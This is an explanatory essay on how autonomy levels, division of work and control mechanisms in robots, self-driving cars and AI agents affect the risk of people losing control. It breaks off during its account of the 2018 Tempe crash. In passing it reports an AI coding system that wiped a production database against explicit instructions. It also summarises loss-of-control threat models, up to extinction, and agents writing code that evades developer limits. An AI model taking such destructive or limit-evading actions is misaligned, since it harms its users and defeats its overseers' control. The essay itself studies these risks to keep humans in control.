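# How the design of autonomous machines affects the risk of losing human control

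## What it means to control a machine and to lose control of it

An autonomous machine is one with sensors and actuators (motors, brakes, grippers and other moving parts) that chooses some of its own actions while it runs. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones are examples. A clockwork toy is not autonomous, because its maker fixed every movement beforehand.

Engineers describe how such a machine works as a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting by which a person or machine steers towards a goal. A thermostat runs a very simple loop in which it measures a room's temperature, compares the reading with the setting, turns the heating on or off, and measures again. A driver in traffic runs a much more complex loop of the same kind. When people use an autonomous machine, its own loop runs inside an outer one in which they watch the machine, judge whether it is doing what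 they want, and step in if it is not.

Three design choices shape the outer loop. The autonomy level is how much a machine may decide and do in a given task and setting before a person must act. Task allocation is the division of sensing, deciding, acting and monitoring between people and machines. The control mechanism is what people use to supervise, correct or stop the machine, such as a red button on its casing or a software update for a whole fleet.

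Suppose a hospital has 200 delivery robots, wheeled cabinets with cameras and one arm each, that carry medicines and blood samples between the pharmacy, the laboratory and the wards. The hospital sets the robots' autonomy level when it lets them choose their own routes but requires a nurse's approval before they enter an isolation room. It allocates tasks by having pharmacists check the drugs, robots carry them, and one person in a control room monitor all 200 machines. Its control mechanisms are a stop button on each robot and a pause command sent over the wireless network. These choices depend on one another. One person can monitor 200 robots only if the robots make most decisions themselves, and the pause command must then be reliable because there may be nobody near a robot to press its stop button.

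### Control as setting and reaching goals

People who write about losing control of machines often do not define control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out this gap and defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a desired state of the world. The definition excludes goals that come true without anyone acting, so nobody controls the sunrise. It also excludes success by luck, so a person who plans to get rich by winning the lottery without cheating does not control whether they become rich.

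In this definition, the entity is whoever sets the goal, and the system is whatever the entity uses to reach it. In the example, the hospital is the entity, and the robots, staff and lifts make up the system. The function f(g, s) represents the relation and gives "yes" when the goal g is plausible and the system s can reliably reach it. The same hospital may get a "yes" for delivering drugs before noon and a "no" for never leaving a drug unattended. Saying that the hospital "controls its robots" is therefore incomplete without naming the goal and who holds it, because the ward sister and the finance director may give different answers about the same fleet.

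On this account control has four requirements, and each can fail on its own.

To have control, an entity must be able to change goals as well as set them. Suppose an infection closes a hospital ward and the robots must stop going there, but only the supplier can change the route table, and the supplier needs a week. The hospital has lost control of where the robots go, even though every robot is working perfectly. Chin and colleagues give the everyday example of a tourist who refuses to leave a blocked road to the airport, misses the flight and loses the whole holiday, because a small goal that isn't revised prevents a larger one from being met.

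The control loop must also work, and it can fail at any stage. On Air France Flight 447, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors, and the unreliable readings eventually led to the crash. The Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software failed to classify her accurately as a pedestrian or predict her path. In other cases, the machine senses and decides correctly, but its brakes fail.

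A working control loop may still be unable to handle its surroundings. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's 1956 "law of requisite variety" states that a system needs enough different responses to counter the disturbances it meets. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do under its settings. The robot's arm may be strong enough to push a laundry trolley out of a corridor, but if its software blocks pushing, perhaps for good reason, the robot stays stuck. The number of simultaneous problems also matters. The person in the control room can free one stranded robot, but cannot cope with the same tools if a lift breaks down and strands sixty at once.

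The remaining requirement is that the goals of the parts serve the goal of the whole. If a delivery company pays its drivers for each barcode scanned at the right address, a driver may scan the code and keep the parcel. The hospital would make the same mistake if it counted a delivery as complete whenever a drawer opened on the right ward, even if nobody was there to take the drugs. Parts can also work against each other without any dishonesty. Two booksellers on Amazon once used programs that set prices in response to each other's offers, and together the programs raised the price of one book above $23 million.

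Giving a robot a wide variety of responses often conflicts with keeping it aligned, since each rule that restricts its behavior also removes a response it might have needed. A designer has to decide how much to restrict the robot, balancing the risk that it improvises badly against the risk that it gets stuck following its rules.

The definition's weakness is that it is broad enough to count a broken thermostat or a coma as a loss of control. The paper accepts this, and adds that such losses have existed for a long time and need no superintelligent machine. It also leaves the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to whoever sets the goal, so two hospitals with identical fleets could disagree about whether they are in control. The four requirements also overlap. For example, the *Challenger* space shuttle broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold, which can be read as too little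 variety in the seal or as a conflict between launching often and launching safely. The framework is useful for finding out how control was lost, but distinguishing a stuck robot from a catastrophe also requires a scale of severity.

### Accidents, control failures and loss of control

An accident is harm that nobody intended, and it can happen while people still have control of the machine. For example, a robot's arm knocks over a drip stand, a nurse presses the stop button, and the robot stops. A control failure is an episode in which people cannot direct or stop a machine but later regain control. If the wireless network drops and thirty robots miss the pause command and keep driving until porters reach the stop buttons, that is a control failure, even if nobody is hurt. Loss of control is a condition in which people can no longer set or correct what machines do.

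One kind of loss of control can turn into another. Chin and colleagues illustrate this with the *Titanic*, which would have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments but sank with five. People can also lose control gradually, without any single identifiable failure, a process known as gradual disempowerment.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grades loss-of-control events by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by keeping the system from doing more damage and by halting the damage already under way. For example, switching off a robot that has handed out the wrong drugs stops it from handing out more, but does not help the patients who have already swallowed them.

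The paper uses these axes to define three grades of loss of control. A "deviation" causes limited harm and is easy to contain, as when an AI coding system wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximal and permanent, as in human extinction. The line between deviation and bounded loss is set at about 1.4 billion dollars of economic damage, adapted from a United States government threshold for national-level events. People do bring some of the bounded cases to an end, and these are very severe control failures in the terms used above.

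The team reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and judged 12 concrete enough to price. Eight fell in the bounded grade and four, all of them extinction, in the strict one. None fell below the threshold. Writers imagined these scenarios, so the counts reflect what the literature has covered and don't measure how likely any of it is. The team notes that extinction may be over-represented because it is easy to price. A worse problem is that the team could not estimate persistence separately, so it used the same economic figure for both axes of its graph, as a footnote explains. Every scenario therefore lands on the diagonal, and the graph cannot distinguish a disaster that is over in minutes from a mild nuisance that lasts for decades. The two axes are still a sensible way to think about the scenarios, but the graph does not test them.

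Many AI researchers use "loss of control" more narrowly. A RAND report that Stix and colleagues quote defines it as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as people losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large international group of experts, uses a stricter definition, in which the systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control".

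Whether a design keeps the machines under control depends on the definition used. Suppose all 200 robots obey every pause command at once but bring the wrong drugs so often that wards run short. The hospital has kept control on the narrow view, because it can stop its robots whenever it likes, but on the view of Chin and colleagues it has lost control of the outcome it cares about, supplying the wards. Stopping the fleet would only worsen the shortages. Now suppose one robot ignores the pause command but delivers everything on time. Oversight has clearly failed, even though the wards get their supplies. Detecting both kinds of failure requires checking whether the robots obey pause commands and whether they deliver what the wards need.

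### From caged arms to foundation-model robots

For decades, industrial robots worked inside metal cages, repeating fixed programs that determined everything they might do. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) describes how safety standards developed around this arrangement, based on the idea that if engineers can map the path of a robot's arm, they can limit the risk with a cage or a laser tripwire.

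A foundation-model robot takes its plans or movements from a large model trained on broad data. The main type of model used is the vision-language-action model. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces its development from a system called RT-2 in 2023 through 89 works up to October 2026. Builders start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work until it outputs motor commands. The result is a policy, usually written π(A | o), which gives the probability of a short sequence of actions A given an observation o. The observation consists of the current camera images, the instruction in words and the robot's joint positions. The robot carries out the sequence, takes a new observation and repeats. Some designs add a planning model above the policy to break a request such as "clean the kitchen" into smaller steps.

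A control loop can run too fast for a person to approve each action. In GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots from the chip maker NVIDIA, the vision-language part runs ten times a second and the motion part issues 120 actions a second. People can approve or refuse a task, or stop the machine, but the model determines the movements in between.

The abilities of these robots have grown quickly. ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026) reports a Google DeepMind demonstration in which a humanoid, told to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf, picked up the can, walked over and placed it there. The company has since announced a successor, which Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presents as its most capable model of this type. General-purpose language models have also begun to control robots, at least in simulation. For 14 tasks in a robotics competition, *One Policy for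 100 Household Tasks* (2026) used an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had solved some that the paper's own trained policy could not.

A robot's reliability varies from task to task in ways that are hard to predict. In Google DeepMind's own tests of Gemini Robotics 2, listed in Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, a humanoid succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb and 36% at screwing one in. With a different pair of hands, it succeeded 76.3% of the time when picking objects from a shelf and 45.7% when picking them from the floor. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

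Nobody can list in advance all the situations that matter. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives a thought experiment in which a robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot has handled lamps and glassware before. Its arm touches nothing along its path, so a collision check would pass the movement, but the cord drags the pitcher off the table. The paper also points to 30 physical trials of a four-legged robot with a safety system that inferred rules from camera images. The robot kept to the boundaries that were drawn correctly, and the remaining failures came from misreading the situation or drawing a boundary in the wrong place.

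A list of forbidden movements would not solve this, because the same movement can be harmless or terrible. Barez gives the example of pouring boiling water, where the tilt and flow are identical whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the models themselves, which learn by imitation, do not represent the consequences of the actions they output, and cannot decline to act. This is not true of every such model. Of the 22 that Kadam and Parsa compare in detail, two predict future observations along with actions, though the description holds for most of the others.

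If the hospital's robot runs a fixed program, engineers can list every corridor, door and lift it will use and test each one. With a foundation model, a nurse can ask the robot to clear the tray beside bed four, and an oxygen tube may be lying across the tray, which the engineers may not have tested for. Training in simulation helps only partly, because models trained there often behave differently in the physical world, a problem known as the "reality gap" (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025, *Embodied AI*). Many existing robots, including industrial arms, still lack this kind of autonomy, and Perlo and colleagues concede that the term "embodied AI" is partly marketing.

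## Choosing how much a machine may decide alone

A hospital keeps a decision from a robot when it requires a nurse's approval before the robot enters an isolation room. Engineers use numbered scales to describe how many decisions a machine may make alone. The scales measure different things, so the same machine can rank high on one and low on another.

### Scales of autonomy

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely operated undersea vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives the shorter wording that most people know, which is roughly as follows.

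| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
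| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own software selects the event for reporting |
| 10 | Decides and acts without any regard to the person |

At Level 5, a person is "in the loop" because the machine cannot act without their approval. At Level 6, they are "on the loop" and can veto an action before it happens. From Level 7 upwards, they are "out of the loop" and have no part in the decision while the machine runs, though they may hear about it afterwards. Levels 7, 8 and 9 give the machine the same power to act and differ only in what it reports.

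A single ladder of this kind treats a decision as one event. Parasuraman and colleagues divide it into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can be anything from manual to automatic. At the isolation room, the robot's camera reads the sign on the door, its software checks the room against a list of infections, the nurse decides whether the robot may enter, and the robot drives in. Only the choice of action is manual, but it depends on the two automatic stages before it. If the camera misreads the sign, the nurse approves entry to a different room from the one shown on the screen.

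The 2000 paper judges a design mainly by how it affects the people who work with it, including their workload and their awareness of what is going on. Its secondary criteria are the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision.

The best-known scale in public debate is for cars, first published in 2014 by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. It grades driving features by what the person in the car still has to do. At Level 0 the driver does everything. A Level 1 feature helps with either speed or steering, and a Level 2 feature handles both while the driver constantly watches the road. At Level 3 the car drives itself, but the user must be ready to take over when alerted and may get at least a few seconds to prepare, as Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation* explains. A Level 4 car never needs its user to take over,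 but it works only in certain places and conditions. Level 5 has no such limits, and no system had reached it by early 2026, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

The car scale leaves out some machine decisions. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a car at any level, even Level 0, may have emergency braking that intervenes without the driver's approval. At the other end of the scale, "driverless" taxis still have remote assistants, people who advise or direct a machine from a distance when it sends a request for help. AVSC (2026), an industry safety consortium, has published guidance on training and assessing these assistants for Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles.

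*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, builds its scale from five roles that a user can take. It was written for software agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps, but the roles fit robots too:

- An operator plans the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A collaborator shares the planning and can take over any part of the agent's work at any time.
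- A consultant gives feedback and can pause the agent, but may have no way to take the controls.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or is about to do something consequential.
- An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

The essay admits that an agent with an approver may not reliably know which actions are consequential. This is a serious gap for a robot. In Tsai and colleagues' example, a robot moves a lamp, and the lamp's cord pulls a pitcher off the table. The robot would not ask for approval, because its software represents the action only as moving a lamp.

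### One robot at three levels

Suppose a hospital robot misreads a bed number and is about to unlock a drawer of heart drugs at bed 14 instead of bed 4. The table shows what happens next under three settings, with the matching Sheridan and Verplank level in brackets.

| Setting | Who can notice the error | How long they have | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse must approve each unlocking (5) | The nurse, on reading the request | As long as they need, because the robot waits | The drawer stays shut and the patient in bed 4 gets the drugs late |
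| The control room can veto within 20 seconds (6) | The person in the control room | 20 seconds | The drawer opens at bed 14 |
| The robot unlocks the drawer and reports it (7) | The patient in bed 14, or a nurse who reads the report | Until the patient takes the drugs | The patient in bed 14 may take the wrong drugs |

The biggest change is between the first two settings, because in the second the machine acts even if nobody responds. The first setting can also be dangerous. A robot that waits for an absent nurse to approve a dose of insulin will always deliver it late, and a late dose can be dangerous too.

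The veto also becomes less useful as more decisions reach the person who holds it. If each of the hospital's 200 robots announces ten unlockings an hour, the control room receives 2,000 announcements an hour, and about eleven countdowns are running at any moment. Nobody can check bed numbers against prescriptions at that rate. The nurse has a milder version of the problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention.

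One remedy they list is to specify what the machine may do without approval, so that requests go to people only when a decision needs human judgement. The hospital could run one fleet at three levels of autonomy, requiring approval for heart drugs, allowing a veto for routine tablets and letting the robots deliver clean linen unsupervised.

### Autonomy as a design decision

The Knight essay argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. With the same model, tools and environment, a developer can build an agent that consults its user before every action or one that never does. A very capable agent can therefore have little autonomy, while even a weak one can work alone if its task is simple and well defined. The essay also separates autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. A program that runs all day without supervision has high autonomy even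 if it can only use a calculator.

If a machine's level of autonomy is a choice, an outsider can check it. The essay proposes that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A new tool or a new setting would invalidate the certificate, and so, presumably, would a software update that lets a robot open doors.

The essay's proposed test fits its argument badly. An evaluator sets a success threshold, runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, and gives it the highest level if it reaches the threshold. If it fails, a user gives approvals in the next round, then feedback, and so on until the agent succeeds. This measures the least help the agent needs, which depends largely on its capability. A capable agent could need very little help to pass even if its developer had set it to ask permission.

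Carmakers' recent decisions support the claim that companies choose the level of automation, though safety was not their main reason. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series, that Mercedes-Benz is likely to do the same in two models, and that Stellantis shelved its own programme in 2025. The Level 3 equipment cost €6,000 to €7,000 and, until recently, worked only in good weather at up to 60 km/h on approved German motorways. The manufacturer is also liable when a Level 3 system is driving. These companies now sell "Level 2+" systems, which let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways in some countries but leave them responsible for the car.

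Meanwhile, Level 2 systems are being allowed to make more decisions. United Nations rules from January 2026 let them start changing lanes or overtaking in some situations without the driver's approval, according to the Hungarian motoring site Vezess' *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026). The driver is still responsible for any accident. A car that used to wait for approval has moved from Level 5 to Level 6 or 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but it is still at Level 2 on the SAE scale. Commercial pressure has kept the official level low and let the machine make more of the decisions.

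How quickly a person can respond limits how much autonomy a designer can choose. UN rules now allow Level 3 driving, in which the car drives itself but the user must take over on request, at up to 130 km/h. At that speed a car covers 36 metres every second. If the user needs five seconds to take over, the car must drive itself safely for another 180 metres, whatever prompted the request. A manufacturer cannot responsibly choose Level 3 for a car that cannot do this. Some tasks also rule out low levels of autonomy, since nobody could approve each movement of a humanoid robot running a model like GR00T N1.

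Someone must decide in advance what a drone will do if its radio link fails, even if a pilot approves every turn while the link works. The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by advisers to the Secretary of Defense, lists automatic return to base among the proven functions that the armed services were not using enough. A remotely controlled drone with this function has a low autonomy level while the link works and a high one when it fails, so anyone who can jam the link can switch the drone to the higher level. The report warns about jamming, since most experience up to then had come from places where the enemy posed little threat to the aircraft.

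Developers can choose how much a machine decides alone, but only within the limits of what it can do safely without help and what people can keep up with. That range is wide for a linen robot moving at walking pace. It is much narrower for a car on a motorway, and the designer also has to choose a level of autonomy for the moments when nobody can reach the machine.

### What a single number hides

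The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy. It had reviewed many military studies of them and found them of little help to designers. It argued that a machine performs many functions at once, and that the division of work between person and computer can differ for each function and change during the mission. A drone might take off under a pilot's control, fly between set points by itself, wait for a person to aim its camera, and land automatically, so no single level would describe the whole flight.

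According to the board, Sheridan's levels gave people a vocabulary for describing who is doing what at a given time, but later planners misread them as a roadmap on which each higher number was a goal. Developers then concentrated on what the computer could do and neglected the displays and tools that people needed to work with it, so the services added staff to fill the gaps. The board reported that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. But it also reported that demand had grown from an expected 20 drone orbits to 85, flown around the clock, so the staffing figure is weak evidence against levels in particular.

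The board proposed looking at each design in three ways instead of using levels. Designers would ask which decisions each person makes, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander. They would also ask how that changes between the start, middle and end of a mission, and what each gain in autonomy makes worse elsewhere. Software tuned for expected conditions works better in those conditions and worse in unexpected ones. An efficient planner can keep following a plan after the facts behind it have changed, as the hospital's route software would if it kept sending robots to a broken lift.

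The board thought the armed forces used too little autonomy, and one of its complaints about levels was that they reinforced fears of machines acting without limits. Researchers who study operators criticize levels for a different reason. In an exchange with their colleague Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of this type may not describe how operators of complex systems behave, and that the models' predictions often don't match what happens in practice.

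Levels are still useful for telling people what their duties are. A driver needs to know whether they may look away from the road, and an insurer needs to know whether to pursue the driver or the manufacturer. In many countries, the line between Level 2 and Level 3 settles both questions, whereas a list of forty functions with a separate setting for each would not help a driver. But under the new UN rules, the driver's job has changed from deciding on a lane change to noticing one that the car has begun, even though their legal duty is the same as before. Designers and regulators will miss changes of this kind unless they also look at the separate functions.

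### How much control people want at home

People who live with a robot may have their own view of how much it should decide alone. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 21 people about four versions of the same wheeled household robot. One acted on its own, one learned from the user's demonstrations, one was steered remotely by a hired operator, and one was steered by the user. Participants watched a video of the robot and read descriptions of the versions. For each version, they then answered six questions, on a five-point scale, about how much in control they would feel.

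The team fitted a statistical model to the answers:

rating = 3.365 − 0.865A − 1.996T + 0.980AT + 1.250U

Here A is 1 if the robot acts autonomously, T is 1 if a third party programs or operates it, and U is 1 if the participant trusts that third party. Each is otherwise 0. The model predicts a rating of 3.4 for the robot that the user steers, 2.5 for the one the user teaches, and 1.5 for the fully autonomous one, whose manufacturer counts as the third party. It predicts 1.4 for the robot with a hired operator, or 2.6 if the participant trusts the operator. Autonomy lowers the rating by 0.865 when the user is in charge, but the AT term cancels that loss when a third party is involved. These participants' ratings depended more on who programmed or operated the robot than on whether it acted autonomously.

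The taught robot's advantage may come partly from its controller, which participants were told they could use to take over if they were dissatisfied. The description of the fully autonomous robot included no such option and added that the robot might start tasks without a command.

Participants then considered eight household tasks, two of which the team dropped from the analysis because they confused people. Participants rated how serious the consequences of each task could be and how involved they wanted to be, and they generally wanted more involvement in the tasks they rated riskier. The paper graphs this relationship but gives no coefficient. For watering plants and fetching the mail, over 90% of the people who stressed the low risk ranked one of the two autonomous robots first. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching medicine after surgery, participants overwhelmingly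 preferred to steer the robot themselves, with one writing "I only trust myself here", and the fully autonomous version came last.

Feeding the dog and playing a board game with an ill mother fell in between. People most often wanted to steer the robot themselves, but they disagreed about the second choice. Some preferred a hired operator because a human would at least be present in some form, while 43% ranked the robot they had taught above the operator.

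The team recruited 21 people aged 18 to 34, 18 of them women, at an American university. None of them used the robots in the study. The results are weak evidence about older or disabled people, who are among the most likely users of such machines. The study also measured what people want, which may not be what works best. Some participants gave the robot they would steer a lower rating because they doubted their own ability to control it.

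### Whether any machine should be fully autonomous

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks software agents by how much the AI model determines, and argues that developers should stop short of the top level. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At successively higher levels, it chooses between paths in a program, chooses tools, and decides whether to continue through many steps. At the top level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code "beyond predefined constraints".

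The team argues that models make mistakes and behave inconsistently, and that an agent that takes many steps builds on its earlier mistakes. At the first four levels, developers still control which code the agent can run, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. But an agent that writes its own code may find ways around limits that its developers thought were enough. The team reviewed 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency, and concluded that the risks to people grow as people give up control, and that full autonomy brings no clear benefit over partial autonomy.

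They add a case from the Cold War, when American computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. (The paper dates the alarm to 1980, but its footnote cites a scare in 1979.) The case shows the value of a human check before an irreversible act. The survey of values is weaker evidence, because the team sorted published claims about agents and did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

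The definition of "fully autonomous" also matters. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) also oppose full autonomy in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, but they define it as AI that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. The Knight essay uses the term for any agent whose user can only watch it or switch it off. A linen robot with a fixed program and no supervisor would be fully autonomous by the Knight essay's definition but not by those of the other two papers.

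Supporters of full autonomy hope that very capable systems could help with problems such as climate change and hunger, or make up for human error and irrationality. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over such systems even if somebody builds them. Another argument is that machines will come to share human aims so well that supervision becomes unnecessary. In their 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that different users want conflicting things anyway.

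A better reply is that human intervention sometimes makes the outcome worse. The Knight essay suggests that when information is too complex for the user to follow, each correction may introduce a mistake that the agent would have avoided, though it reports no measurements. Vezess reports that road-safety researchers think it unrealistic to expect a driver to take back control instantly after a long period of passive watching. A driver who grabs the wheel halfway through a swerve could cause the crash that the car was about to avoid. In the hospital, a robot might brake for a child whom the porter behind it cannot see. If the porter can override the brakes, the robot may hit the child.

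This is a strong argument against giving people the final decision at every moment, but a much weaker one against letting them set limits beforehand, switch the machine off, or change it afterwards. Even the most autonomous agent in the Knight essay has an off-switch. The hospital can let its robots brake without permission and still have its engineers rewrite the braking rule later.

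## Dividing work between people and machines

After a hospital decides how much its robots may do alone, it has to decide what its staff will do. The obvious method is to give each job to whichever does it better, the staff or the robots, and engineers have had a list for this since 1951.

### Fitts's list

The list comes from an American report on air navigation and traffic control. Ten researchers wrote the report, but the list is named after the psychologist Paul Fitts. Its 11 statements compare people with the machines of the time.

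| People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including calculating |
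| Reasoning from particular cases to general rules | Doing many complex things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

According to this list, robots should carry the hospital's drugs and pharmacists should decide what to do about an odd prescription. Some entries are out of date, since computers now keep the hospital's long-term records, but the list is still in use. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, judged it by six criteria for scientific theories, including plausibility and interpretability, and found that it meets all six despite extensive criticism. Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, tested it in a physical task in which a person and a robot share control of position and force.

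The main objection to the list is that it assigns each job to either people or machines, when most work needs both. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, reported that several researchers already thought the list insufficient because it does not consider how people and computers will work together or how the people will keep their skills and motivation. The hospital's porters may be better than its robots at improvising a route when a lift breaks down. But if robots make every ordinary delivery, the porters will gradually forget which corridors connect, and a manager following the list will still rely on them to improvise.

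The division of work can also shift as the job proceeds. The robotics reference page *Autonomy* describes "mixed-initiative" interaction, in which the person and the robot each contribute what they do best when it is most useful. According to the page, working with a person as a peer may be harder for a robot than full autonomy, because the robot must be able to act entirely alone at the right times and may also need social skills.

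### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge was writing about process industries such as chemical plants, where computers had taken over much of the routine control. In her account, designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can. The operators are left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. Usually the operators must watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

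Taking over requires skills that the operators no longer practise. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, but one who is out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. He then cannot easily tell whether the readings result from a fault in the plant or from his own mistakes. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without use. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

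Operators also need a current picture of what the plant is doing, and building one takes time. People who controlled plants manually would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must act quickly after an alarm doesn't have time to do this, and so makes decisions based on very little information.

Watching the system is no easier. Studies of vigilance had found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on something that rarely changes. Designers therefore add alarms, but somebody then has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Checking the computer's decisions is a deeper problem, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If a company installs a computer because human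 judgement is not good enough for the task, the judgement of the person watching it is not good enough to tell whether the computer is right.

In an emergency, something is probably wrong with the process, so the usual actions won't work. The operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than normal, but is likely to have the opposite.

Suppose the hospital's routing software fails while 200 robots are in the corridors. The control room operator, who has not directed a robot by hand for a year, must find out where each robot is, which ones carry urgent drugs, and which are blocking a fire door.

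Operators get practice from dealing with alarms, so those at plants with the most reliable automation get the least, and these plants may need to spend the most on training. At one plant that Bainbridge knew of, operators found their own way to get practice, switching the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present.

Her paper is mostly reasoning based on a small number of studies. Nearly thirty years later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three fields to look for ironies that persisted. Case studies cannot show how large the effect is, or how it changes as a designer automates more of the task.

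### What happens when the automation fails

A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A design counted as more automated if the machine did more within a stage of the work, such as analysing information, or if it also took on a later stage, such as choosing an action.

The experiments measured very different things, so the researchers reduced each one to rankings. They ordered its designs from least to most automated, ordered them again by how well people did, and compared the two orders using a statistic called Kendall's τ. If no designs tie, it is

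τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs in which the more automated design did better and D is the number in which it did worse. A τ of 1 means that every increase in automation improved the result, and −1 means that every increase made it worse. The size of the improvement does not affect τ.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average τ with more automation |
|---|---|---|
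| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped people while it worked and left them worse at the task when it stopped. The first result is strong, and the second is weaker but still statistically significant. The loss of awareness was only just significant, and the workload result just missed significance. Two experiments found that more automation made the work feel much harder.

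In an experiment that fits the pattern, Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robot arm with automation at different stages of the task, in both routine and abnormal situations. Of the experiments in the meta-analysis, theirs showed the greatest benefit in routine work and the largest drop in workload, but also the largest loss of awareness.

The trade-off was sharpest between designs that only analyse information and designs that also select actions. In the six experiments that included both, the average τ rose to +0.68 for routine work and fell to −0.90 for work after a breakdown. The researchers suggest that choosing an action keeps a person aware of what is going on in a way that reading the machine's analysis does not. If so, a hospital robot that shows a nurse three possible routes would leave her better prepared for a failure than one that picks the route itself.

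The −0.90 deserves some caution, because only two of the six experiments measured how people performed after a breakdown. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning are also wary of predicting performance from such experiments, because they hold that complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from laboratory results. The direction of the effect agrees with Bainbridge's argument, but the figures are a poor guide to how badly a particular control room would cope.

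### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the fullest account of how Uber had divided the driving between software and a person.

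Uber's software steered, accelerated and braked. An operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road and the software, keep her hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency.

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or changing the braking very abruptly. It then held off braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. It did not alert her at this point. If the danger remained after that second, the software braked hard only if it could prevent the crash within its braking limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. Uber chose this design because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

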